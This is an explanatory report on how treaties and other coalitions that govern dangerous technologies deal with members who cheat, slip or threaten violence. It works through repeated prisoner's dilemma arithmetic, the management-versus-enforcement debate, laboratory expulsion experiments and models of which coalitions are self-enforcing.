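# How coalitions that govern dangerous technologies handle members who defect or cannot be trusted

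## What it means for a member to spoil a coalition

A coalition, in this report, is a group of states, firms or people who have agreed to limit a harmful capability or to control it jointly. Examples include the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the governments that coordinate their rules on exporting sensitive machinery, and the AI companies that pledged in 2026 to slow work on their most capable models. All of these groups depend on members who hold part of the capability. A treaty against nerve gas has to include the states that can make it, whatever their record, because an agreement among the others would control very little.

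Some members will be unreliable. The basic failure is defection, which means breaking the agreed limits, openly or in secret, while other members keep them. Members defect for different reasons, so a threat that restrains one government may have no effect on another.

### Four kinds of unreliable member

The calculating cheat weighs the gain from breaking the limits against the chance that others will find out and how they would respond. It keeps the agreement as long as cheating looks worse than complying. Such a member is usually patient and hides its violations carefully, but it responds to incentives.

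An impulsive member gives little weight to anything beyond the near future. It may break the coalition's limits openly, even though it knows it will suffer for it later. A government that expects to fall within months, or a firm about to run out of money, can have the same short horizon even if nobody involved is rash by temperament.

An erratic member intends to respect the limits but sometimes fails. For example, a local commander might ignore an order, or a licensing office might approve a shipment it should have stopped. The other members see the violation but have to guess whether it was deliberate.

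Finally, a member may use or threaten violence against its partners or the people who carry out the agreement. A spoiler is a party that acts to wreck an agreement, and the political scientist Stephen Stedman's original definition, written for peace processes, requires violence. Violence makes it riskier for the other members to stay loyal, and it can frighten them out of punishing a breach that they have all seen.

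Real members can fit more than one of these descriptions and can move between them. An election, a coup, a succession or a company board vote can replace a patient leader with an impulsive one within a day. The member still has its stockpile and is still a party to the treaty, so the coalition now relies on someone it never bargained with.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The standard model of the temptation to defect is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues at the Rand Corporation play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both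 confess, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

For a coalition, staying silent corresponds to keeping the limits, and confessing corresponds to defecting. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, where higher is better. Each cell below lists member A's payoff first.

| | B keeps the limits | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

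If B keeps the limits, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by keeping the limits and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B, so if both follow their own interest, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get by keeping the limits together.

Repetition can change this, because a member who defects now can lose the other's cooperation later. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor (δ), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round compared with this one. A payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now if δ is 0.9, and 3 if δ is 0.3.

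Take the harshest rule available in this game, which game theorists call Grim: each member keeps the limits until somebody defects, and after that both defect for good. A member who keeps the limits for ever receives

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A member who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the limits is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

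δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-time gain from defecting. The denominator is the best payoff, which goes to a lone defector, minus the payoff once cooperation has collapsed. Waiting before defecting does not change the test, because the member faces the same choice in each round.

A patient member with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 3/0.1 = 30 from cooperating and 5 + 0.9/0.1 = 14 from defecting, so it cooperates. An impulsive member with a discount factor of 0.3 gets 3/0.7, or about 4.3, from cooperating and 5 + 0.3/0.7, or about 5.4, from defecting. It defects even though it understands and believes the threat of losing cooperation permanently. That is already the worst punishment the other player can impose within the game, so no threat of later punishment there can deter this member. Penalties from outside the game could, in principle, but they would have to lower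 its payoff after defecting from 1 to about −1.7 in every later round just to make the two totals equal.

### What the condition leaves out

The calculation assumes that the others notice a defection at once. If a calculating cheat can collect 5 for several rounds before anyone finds out, the condition for keeping the limits becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5, where k is the number of rounds of undetected cheating. The patient member at 0.9 still prefers to keep the limits if the others would discover its cheating after six rounds, but prefers to cheat if discovery would take seven. Verification, or checking whether members keep the limits, therefore matters most with members who are patient enough for a threat to deter them.

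As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it makes little mathematical difference whether the discount factor δ stands for impatience or for the chance of another round. Both can affect a leader. Suppose a leader values next year at 0.9 of this year, has only an even chance of still being in office then, and cares about nothing after leaving. The leader's effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, just below the threshold. A member can therefore become unreliable when its leader's prospects of staying in office worsen, even before the leader is replaced.

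In theory, a fixed end date is even worse. Both players defect in a known last round because there is no later round in which to punish them. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In experiments, however, cooperation often lasts through most of a game of known length and then collapses near the end.

Meeting the condition makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. In most of the experiments, each round was followed by another with a known probability, which served as the discount factor. In their first game, 34% of subjects cooperated in the opening round where that probability was too low to support cooperation, and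 51% did where it was high enough. By their fifteenth game the figures were about 17% and 53%, so much of the difference came with experience. The condition clearly mattered, but nearly half of the experienced subjects still opened with defection in games where mutual cooperation could have lasted.

One reason is doubt about the other player. The threshold of 0.5 assumes a partner who is certain to cooperate first, and leaves out the 0 that a member gets if it keeps the limits alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also consider a stricter test, in which cooperating must be the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow Grim or always defect. With the payoffs used here, that test requires a discount factor of at least 0.6. At 0.9 a member needs to put only about a 6% chance on the other being a cooperator, while at exactly 0.5 it needs to be certain, so reassurance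 can help a good deal in a coalition whose members are only moderately patient. Even where the game passed the stricter test, only 63% of experienced subjects cooperated.

### Members who do not respond to later punishment

*The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation* (Kim, 2023) gives evidence that impatience itself causes defection. Subjects made all their decisions in one laboratory session, but Kim spread the payments for successive rounds over weeks for some and over months for others. Subjects on weekly payments, who had a shorter wait for the next round's money, cooperated more. Cooperation rose again when Kim also delayed the payment for the first round, so that no money was available immediately.

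The second result concerns present bias, an extra preference for immediate payoffs over all later ones. It can undo cooperation even in a member who looks patient enough. Suppose a member has a discount factor of 0.6, which passes the basic test, but also halves the value of every payoff after today's. Cooperating is then worth 5.25 and defecting 5.75. Kim's finding suggests settling a present-biased member's obligations before the temptation to defect arises, though laboratory subjects playing for modest sums differ greatly from a cabinet or a board of directors.

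A coalition could also bring the penalty forward by taking a deposit that a member loses if it defects. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) examines such schemes in games with a fixed number of rounds and finds that none can sustain mutual cooperation with a deposit smaller than the one-shot temptation in the final round, whatever the discount factor. In the game above, the temptation is 5 − 3 = 2, so a member that loses a deposit of 2 at the moment it defects ends up with 3, the same as if it had cooperated. But an impulsive member with a discount factor of 0.3 values a deposit returned a round later at only 30% of its face value, so in a single round the deposit would have to be nearly 7 to have the same effect.

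Rewards can also come early. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2023), players with different discount factors played repeated coordination games, in which the difficulty is to settle on a joint plan. The more impatient players tended to get the higher payoffs first, and even small differences in patience significantly reduced coordination failures. This gives some support to rewarding an impatient member at the start and its patient partners later, although the games were not prisoner's dilemmas, so the temptation to cheat was weaker than in an arms agreement.

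Erratic members need different treatment again, because punishing accidental defections harshly does harm. Suppose two members both follow Grim, which defects forever once the other player has defected, and each slips by accident in 1% of rounds. Cooperation will more likely than not have ended for good within 35 rounds, although neither member meant to defect. Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is milder but has a similar weakness. One slip sets off a long run of alternating retaliation, and over time the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25, which is what two players choosing at random would get.

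More forgiving rules do better when slips are uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a generous version of Tit for Tat that lets some defections pass, and gives a formula for the largest share a player can forgive before others start to exploit it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula gives one defection in three. (The entry puts the figure at 25%, which does not follow from its formula.) Generosity stops being useful as errors become frequent, because a partner whose moves are close to random does not reciprocate.

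Knowing whether a breach was deliberate helps a great deal. In the experiments of *It's the thought that counts* (2015), a random error sometimes changed a player's chosen move. When players could see what the other player had intended, they cooperated about as much as in games without errors, and most responded to intentions alone. Where cooperation brought small returns, some punished accidents as well. Governments rarely see one another's intentions so clearly, and a member that cheats deliberately will naturally describe its violations as mistakes.

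### Responses, and the questions for each case

A coalition has five broad responses to an unreliable member.

- **Help.** The others can supply money, training or equipment, which suits a member that breaks the limits because its own controls are poor.
- **Reward.** They can make keeping the limits more profitable, preferably soon enough for an impatient member to care.
- **Punish.** They can impose costs after a violation, which works on members who look ahead and expect the others to find out.
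- **Exclude.** They can expel the member, suspend its rights or carry on without it.
- **Remove the ability to act alone.** They can arrange shared control, under which a capability works only if several parties consent.

Exclusion can be a milder punishment than continued mutual defection. Some versions of the prisoner's dilemma let either player leave for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If that payoff is 2, the loyal member does better by leaving a defector than by staying to trade defections at 1 each. But the defector also gets 2, so the discount factor needed to deter it rises from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. A member that can do tolerably well outside the coalition therefore has less reason to fear expulsion.

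The historical and current cases, which run from civil-war peace agreements to proposed treaties on AI, differ in almost everything else, but the same four questions apply to each of them:

1. What kind of unreliability did the member show? The answer may change partway through, particularly when a new leader takes over.
2. What could the others see? They may have known of a breach without knowing who ordered it, or suspected one for years without proof.
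3. What could they do about it? This depends on the agreement's rules, and also on whether the member could block a decision or retaliate.
4. What happened, both to the member and to the limits that the coalition existed to keep?

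## Punishing violations: how much an agreement needs

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a patient member keeps to the limits only because it would lose more later by breaking them, which makes punishment look indispensable. Many international lawyers doubt that treaties work this way. Governments seldom impose sanctions on one another for breaking a treaty, yet most treaties seem to hold. In the 1990s scholars disagreed about why. The management school holds that most violations are not deliberate, so a coalition should help its members comply and make their conduct visible to one another. The enforcement school replies that sanctions are rare largely because states avoid agreements that would need them.

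### The case for managing violations

Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume in *On Compliance* that states tend to keep their treaties. Governments spend years negotiating the terms and sign only what suits them reasonably well. Officials then follow the treaty as they would any other rule, because they do not have time to keep reweighing its advantages and disadvantages. Most governments also feel some obligation to keep their promises. Chayes and Chayes admit that no statistics could prove the assumption, because nobody knows how to count compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

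If states usually mean to comply, one explanation for breaches is vague wording. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required early-warning radars to be on the edge of each country's territory, and lawyers could argue either way about whether Soviet radars 400 kilometres inside the border complied.

Some members cannot do what they promised. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported how much they used. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the figures. Even rich states have trouble controlling private firms. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both countries restricted such exports.

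Large changes also take time. The 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, START, gave each side seven years to make its cuts, so a count in the second year would have been weak evidence of whether either side meant to comply.

Sanctions do little to solve these problems. Chayes and Chayes instead recommend better ways of settling disputes over what the agreement means, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each member is doing. If a member still resists, the others press it to explain itself, which Chayes and Chayes call jawboning. As its excuses fail, the member has to choose between complying and openly defying the rule.

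Chayes and Chayes's main example is a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union built it about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed it across Soviet territory. Moscow maintained for years that the radar tracked objects in space, then acknowledged that it breached the ABM Treaty and agreed to eliminate the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout. But the United States had also made progress on further arms agreements depend on resolving the radar dispute, so Moscow risked more than embarrassment. Japan joined a moratorium on whaling only after years of fruitless appeals, when Washington threatened trade sanctions. Chayes and Chayes report the American pressure in both cases, and they accept coercion in flagrant cases.

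They also argue that a coalition can tolerate some violations. American police rarely stop a driver who is going slightly over the speed limit, and the roads still work. A coalition can tolerate less when the stakes are higher, so it has less room for violations involving nuclear warheads than for late paperwork.

### Good compliance with undemanding treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agree that states mostly comply but deny that this shows enforcement is unimportant. They explain why with a story about school orchestras.

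Suppose a school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and at fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. Both counts are low and about the same, but this doesn't show that rehearsals are a waste of money. Orchestras choose what they play, and those with little time to rehearse have probably switched to easier pieces, which a count of mistakes would not show.

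States choose their treaties in the same way, and a deep agreement is like a difficult piece. An agreement's depth is how far it makes members depart from what they would have done without it. A state can comply perfectly with a shallow treaty while barely changing what it does.

Several well-known agreements fit this description. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly existing levels. Its successor let each side increase its total of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set ambitious limits on warships, which its members repeatedly broke. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers each came to nearly 36,000 tons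 under a limit of 33,000. Vague wording or a weak capacity to comply can hardly explain ships of that size.

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports that he and two colleagues scored 50 environmental agreements for depth and for the strength of their enforcement provisions. The deeper agreements tended to have stronger provisions, with a correlation of 0.74. Thirty-five of the 50 had no such provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, which looks like support for the management school until depth is taken into account.

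That figure needs some caution because the researchers measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since each agreement, which credits the treaty with changes that might have happened anyway. Downs calls the measure crude. The correlation shows that governments tend to write penalties into demanding agreements, but not that the penalties produced the results.

Some deep agreements had little enforcement behind them, including the treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut conventional forces in Europe at the end of the Cold War. Downs and colleagues count these as possible counterexamples, but point out that the Soviet Union was changing so fast that nobody can say what it would have done without them. They also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They concentrate on enforcement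 because governments know how to threaten a penalty but know much less about how to change what other governments want.

The two schools also disagree about what a violation reveals. A member that breaks a vague rule may have wanted it vague, and negotiators sometimes leave a clause unclear because they could not agree on it. A government that lacks inspectors may have decided not to pay for them. Downs warns that sending money to such a member could lead it and the others to treat compliance as less urgent. A coalition can partly test whether a member lacks the means to comply by offering help that is useful only for complying, such as equipment for destroying weapons. If the member refuses, its claim that it lacks the means becomes less credible.

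### How depth raises the punishment needed

Downs and colleagues illustrate the link between depth and punishment with a model of two trading states. Without a treaty, each charges a tariff of 100%. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same percentage. If one state cheats, even slightly, the other abandons the treaty for a fixed number of periods before both return to it. The discount factor is 0.95, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5%.

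In this model, the threat of a two-period punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments. The deepest sustainable cut is 37.19%, which requires a threat never to return to the treaty. With any deeper cut, a state would gain more by cheating than it would lose even from permanent punishment.

The limit exists because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as tariff cuts deepen. Before the treaty, each state sets the tariff that suits it best. A small cut from that level does it little harm, so it would gain little by cheating on a shallow treaty. Each further cut harms it more than the last, while the benefit from its partner's lower tariff grows more steadily.

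A simplified version, with payoffs chosen to make the arithmetic easy, shows the effect. Suppose that the treaty's benefit in each period equals the size of the cut in percentage points, and that the one-time gain from cheating equals half the square of that number. A cheat takes its gain now and then loses the treaty's benefit for n periods. The threat deters it if

gain from cheating ≤ benefit × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

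With δ at 0.95, the punishments come out as follows.

| Tariff cut | Benefit per period | One-time gain from cheating | Periods of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 12.5 | 3 |
| 10% | 10 | 50 | 6 |
| 20% | 20 | 200 | 15 |
| 30% | 30 | 450 | 31 |
| 40% | 40 | 800 | No length is enough |

Doubling the cut doubles the treaty's benefit but quadruples the gain from cheating. A state that loses the treaty for ever loses only 19 times the benefit of one period (0.95/0.05), because it discounts the future. The largest cut the treaty can sustain in this version is therefore 38%.

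The violator has to lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the violation. Downs and colleagues stress that the punishment does not have to equal the harm done to the victim. It also does not have to take the same form as the violation. Downs notes that states can answer overfishing with a fine, or by halting talks on an unrelated matter. This matters for dangerous technologies, where punishing in kind might mean building the weapon that the coalition exists to prevent.

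### Deterring a violation that may stay hidden

In the tariff model, everyone sees a violation as soon as it happens. If members can hide what they do, the penalty has to make up for the cases that nobody discovers. The simplest test is that

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation.

Suppose a secret weapons programme is worth 10 to a member, and the others have a 40% chance of finding it. A penalty of 20 has an expected cost of only 8, so the member goes ahead. The coalition could raise the penalty above 25. It could also improve its verification until the chance of detection reached 60%, which would raise the expected cost to 12. Either would work on a member that weighs risks coolly and cares about the future. (The example assumes that a member keeps its gain even when caught. If the others could also take that away, a smaller penalty would do.)

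Rules on oil tankers show how the two parts of the test work together. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea. Inspectors could rarely see what captains did at sea, and discharges were several times the legal limit. New rules in 1978 required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could check in port, and almost all tankers complied.

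Chayes and Chayes treat this as a success for easier monitoring. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. Because violations became easier to detect and penalties became stronger, the case cannot show which change mattered more. It does suggest writing rules about things inspectors can see.

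To deter cheating, detection must also lead to a response. The political scientist Fred Iklé made this point in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation study, and developed it in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" He wrote that a state may cheat even when it expects to be caught, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response. In the example above, suppose there is a 60% chance of detection, but only a 50% chance that the others then impose the penalty of 20. The expected penalty falls from 12 to 6, and the programme is worth the risk again.

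### Punishing members who slip

The long punishments that deter calculating cheats also fall on well-meaning members who slip. Under Grim, one member who slips in 5% of rounds would end cooperation after 1/0.05 = 20 rounds on average, and ten such members would end it after about 2.5 rounds.

A temporary punishment does less damage, though a deep agreement may need a long one. Under the punishments in the table above, if a single member slips 5% of the time, a treaty with a six-period punishment is in force about 77% of the time. With the 31-period punishment that a 30% cut requires, it is in force only 39% of the time. The result is worse in practice, because a treaty that keeps breaking down benefits its members less, so the threat of suspending it deters them less.

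A coalition can reduce the damage by asking for more evidence before it punishes. Downs describes strategies that combine a heavy penalty with a high threshold of proof, so that minor or doubtful breaches go unpunished. The less reliable the information, the higher the threshold should be. Politicians find a high threshold hard to defend, because opponents can accuse them of ignoring violations.

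Coalitions can also change how members respond to a breach. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) uses computer tournaments, simulations and theory to compare three ways of coping with accidental errors. Two of these ways modify Tit for Tat, the rule of copying the other player's last move.

- **Generosity.** Letting some defections pass does well against players whose own rules make no allowance for error.
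- **Contrition.** A player that has defected by accident accepts the other's retaliation and does not answer it. The retaliation stops after one round. When the other players have also adapted to errors, contrition restores cooperation faster than generosity.
- **Pavlov.** The player repeats its last move if that brought a high payoff and switches if it brought a low one.

With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, two Pavlov players recover quickly from a slip. The one that slipped gets 5 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, and both go back to cooperating. But Pavlov copes badly with a calculating cheat. Against a player that always defects, it keeps switching between cooperating and defecting, so the cheat gets 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3 a round. That is as much as the cheat would earn by keeping the limits, and the higher payoff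 comes first.

People seem to benefit from leniency as well. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that errors reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict Tit for Tat, and that a more generous partner helped.

Contrition is the most attractive of the three for a coalition, because a member that accepts a penalty for its own mistake gives up something a cheat would want to keep. But it works only if both sides agree about who broke the limits first. If each government believes it is retaliating, each will wait for the other to show contrition.

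### Who pays for the punishment

Punishing a member usually hurts the other members too. Iklé distinguished two military responses to a broken arms agreement. In the first, the injured states restore the position they would have been in without the agreement, for example by resuming the tests they had given up. He thought this a weak deterrent, because a cheat gets ahead if nobody notices and is back where it started if somebody does. This reasoning holds only if the cheat never valued the agreement much, because otherwise it would lose limits on its rivals that it wanted to keep.

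The injured states can go further and build up their forces until the violator is worse off than before. That threat is believable only if they are visibly ready for what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" of higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race. He expected governments to hesitate, because punishing one breach could endanger other policies they cared about more. He did not expect world opinion to make up for their hesitation, since people soon forget.

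Forty years later, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) found that governments had many more tools to deal with violations, including inspection bodies and a larger role for the UN Security Council. They were still reluctant to act, particularly when a violation did not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. Disputing American evidence was also more convenient than acting on it.

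Some governments prefer weak penalties because they expect to break the rules themselves. Downs suggests that this explains the mild enforcement of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty before 1995. Leaders wanted penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough that they could still protect an industry in a bad recession.

The economist Scott Barrett (1994) used two models to study environmental treaties that no outside authority can enforce. One model requires the agreement to be "renegotiation-proof", meaning that after a breach the members must not all prefer to cancel the punishment and carry on as before. When many countries share the resource, a treaty in either model achieves little more than the countries would manage without one.

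Suppose that keeping a limit costs each member 10, and that every member who keeps it provides a benefit of 4 to each member, itself included. With three members, full cooperation gives each 3 × 4 − 10 = 2. If one breaks the limit, the other two can punish it by ignoring the limit for a round while the violator makes amends by keeping it alone. The punishers then get 4 each instead of 2, so they are willing to punish. Compared with full cooperation, the violator gains 6 by cheating and loses 8 in the next round, which is enough to deter it if its discount factor is at least 0.75.

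With five members, full cooperation gives each 5 × 4 − 10 = 10. The same punishment would leave the four punishers with only 4 each. They would rather forgive the violator, and it knows that. The larger group gains more from cooperation, so it loses more by suspending cooperation.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 can be few enough for others. In the example, if keeping the limit cost each member 20 and the benefit stayed at 4, six members could sustain the threat. But each would then get only 4 from full cooperation, compared with the 10 that each of five members could get at the lower cost. Penalties from outside the agreement, such as trade restrictions, can avoid this problem if they cost the punishers little and the violator a lot.

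### A long future makes bargaining harder

Patience helps a coalition enforce an agreement, but it can also stop the members from reaching one. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over the terms, then enforce them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier because a cheater has more to lose. But the terms will also apply for longer, so each state has more reason to hold out for better ones.

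In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a state can accept an agreement worth 3 a round today, or hold out for one worth 4 while getting 1 a round in the meantime. A state that was sure of getting the better agreement would wait up to seven rounds for it if its discount factor were 0.95, but not even one round if it were 0.6. If two patient states both hold out, neither is under any limits while they argue.

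Fearon uses this to explain damaging standoffs in trade and arms control talks between states that would all gain from a deal. A government's eagerness to sign is also poor evidence that it will comply, because an impatient government has less reason to hold out over the terms or to keep them once it has signed.

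## Expelling a member: when it helps and when it breaks the coalition

Expelling a member can harm the others less than suspending the whole agreement, because they can keep cooperating and lose little if the member contributed nothing. Groups in laboratory experiments expel members sparingly and with good results, but the people they expel don't take a dangerous technology with them.

### Voting members out in the laboratory

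Economists study expulsion with public-goods games, which extend the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups. In each round, every player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The pot grows, and all players share it equally, including those who put in nothing.

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, had 128 Brown University students play in groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, each student received 10 experimental dollars to keep or put in a shared pot. Every dollar in the pot paid 0.20 to each member, so it earned the group 3.20 but returned only 0.20 to the contributor. In the ordinary game, without expulsion, students contributed 67% of their money in the first round, 31% in the third and 8% in the last.

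In the expulsion game, the students could also vote against one another after every round except the last. They saw what each member had contributed. If at least half of the current members voted against someone, that person spent the remaining rounds in a second group, whose members received only 5 dollars a round. Each vote for a successful expulsion cost the voter 0.25 dollars. Students who had already played the ordinary game began by contributing 83%, and those still in the main group reached about 98% by the twelfth round. Other groups played the expulsion game twice, and every remaining member contributed everything for four rounds of the second game.

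Groups needed to expel few members. Groups of 16 that had played the ordinary game first expelled an average of 4.5 members. Those that played the expulsion game twice expelled an average of 2.25 the first time and 1.25 the second. Students who received some votes, but too few to be expelled, usually contributed more in the next round. In every session, average earnings were higher than in the ordinary game, even counting the expelled students.

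The payoffs help explain why the threat worked so well. If all 16 members contribute everything, each earns 32 dollars a round. A member who keeps the 10 dollars while the others contribute earns 40, a gain of 8. After expulsion, that member would earn about 5 a round, or 27 less than before, because contributions in the second group soon stopped. Even a member with a discount factor of 0.3, whom no punishment in the earlier two-player game could deter, would value one round of that loss at 27 × 0.3 = 8.1 dollars, slightly more than the gain. Expulsion can restrain impatient members if they would do badly enough outside the group and expect the others to vote them out.

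Contributions fell sharply in the last round, when no vote followed. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that the threat of expulsion had kept members from developing trust in one another. If so, a coalition that relies on this threat cannot count on goodwill to replace it later.

Losing a member matters more in a small group. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, tested this with 96 students in Bonn, who played in groups of six for ten rounds with expulsion votes and ten without. Each token in the pot paid 0.6 to every member, so each expulsion lowered the maximum the remaining members could earn. Expelled students kept their 10 tokens a round but took no further part.

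The groups expelled 33 of the 96 students. After the first rounds, those who remained contributed more than 80% of their tokens. The average drops to about 70% if expelled students are counted as contributing nothing, but that is still well above the level without votes. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues, who published the study in 2010, reported that contributions were significantly higher with voting except in the first and last rounds, and that earnings were higher overall.

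A few of the students at Brown voted to expel high contributors, though none of these votes succeeded. Students who contributed less themselves tended to cast more votes against low contributors, so eagerness to expel others did not show that a student was loyal.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found a more serious version of this problem. They ran a public-goods game with 16 groups of participants around the world and let players pay to reduce one another's earnings. In some places, players punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some this cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. Such punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. Revenge is one likely motive, since players who have been punished may blame the most cooperative members. If a coalition lets all its members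 vote on expulsion, those who cheat could likewise use their votes against cooperative members.

### Which coalitions are safe from their own members

Every vote counted equally in these experiments, but governments, armies and companies differ in power. A member that helps to expel another may also be expelled next. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models this problem with a focus on regimes where those who lose a power struggle can lose everything.

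Each member has a known amount of power, and any group with more than half of the coalition's total power can remove the rest. The remaining members divide the benefits in proportion to their power, so each prefers a smaller coalition as long as it still belongs. Removed members lose their power and never return. Most importantly, members cannot make binding promises, so a member that helps its partner today has no guarantee that the partner will spare it tomorrow.

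A coalition is self-enforcing if no group strong enough to break it would gain by doing so. A coalition of two is therefore safe only if its members are equally strong. Otherwise, the stronger member holds more than half of the power and can remove the weaker one.

In a coalition of three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could remove the third, because together they hold more than half of the total of 12. But if the 3 and the 4 removed the 5, the 4 would then remove the 3. If the 5 joined either of the others to remove the third member, the 5 would then remove its partner. The weaker member of each pair foresees this and refuses to join, so all three stay.

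If the strongest member's power falls from 5 to 4, the two members with power 4 hold 8 of the total of 11, and neither could remove the other afterwards. They therefore expel the weakest member, even though its power is still 3 and its conduct has not changed.

In a coalition whose members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weakest hold 12 of the total of 22, enough to remove the strongest. They can do this safely because a coalition of 3, 4 and 5 is self-enforcing. The strongest member cannot save itself by finding partners, because it would hold more than half of the power in any smaller group and could then remove them. With a power of 12, it would keep its place because the other three would hold exactly half of the total, and with 13 it could remove everyone else.

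Safeguards against removal can lead to the weakest member being expelled. If the 5 could bind itself never to remove the 4, the two would remove the 3. A stricter rule for removing members can have the same effect. Suppose removal requires more than two-thirds of the power. The 4 and the 5 hold 9 of 12, which is enough to remove the 3. Afterwards the 5 would hold only 5 of 9, too little to remove the 4, so the 4 can safely help remove the 3.

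One impatient member can also bring down a coalition that would have lasted if all its members were patient. Suppose that each removal takes a round, and that the member with a power of 3 has a discount factor of 0.3. Its share of the benefits is 3/12, or 0.25 a round, and keeping that forever is worth 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36. If it helps the member with a power of 5 to remove the member with a power of 4, it gets 3/8, or 0.375, for one round and then nothing, because the stronger member removes it next. It therefore takes the offer, and the member with a power of 5 ends up alone.

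Power is also harder to measure in practice than in the model. OpenAI's board had enough votes to dismiss the company's chief executive in 2023 and did so, but it reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. When a coalition governs a dangerous technology, expelling a member also usually leaves that member's power intact.

### When the expelled member keeps the capability

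Cinyabuguma and colleagues note that expulsion cannot work for goods such as national defence or clean air, because nobody can shut one person out of the benefits. Arms limits are partly like this, since a state expelled from a ban on nerve gas still benefits from its neighbours having none. It also keeps its chemists and factories, and may no longer have to admit inspectors.

The coalition therefore needs to compare the harm it expects from the member inside with the harm it expects outside:

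harm inside = chance of misuse inside × damage + cost of the member's presence

harm outside = chance of misuse outside × damage

A member can harm a coalition from inside by blocking decisions, passing on secrets, and encouraging violations by others who see it go unpunished. Expulsion makes sense if the member would do more harm inside the coalition than outside it.

Suppose a member's misuse of the technology would do 1,000 units of damage, and the yearly chance of misuse is 2% if the member stays in the coalition and 5% if it is expelled. If its presence also does the other members 10 units of harm a year, the expected yearly harm is 20 + 10 = 30 if it stays and 50 if it is expelled, so they should keep it. They should expel it only if its presence does them more than 30 units of harm a year. If misuse would do 10,000 units of damage, that threshold would rise to 300. The more destructive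 the capability, the more trouble a coalition should tolerate from a member, as long as membership restrains it.

Some members cheat as freely inside the coalition as they would outside it, so any disadvantage of keeping them is a reason to expel them. Membership can even make misuse more likely by giving them access to technology or to information about how the others detect violations.
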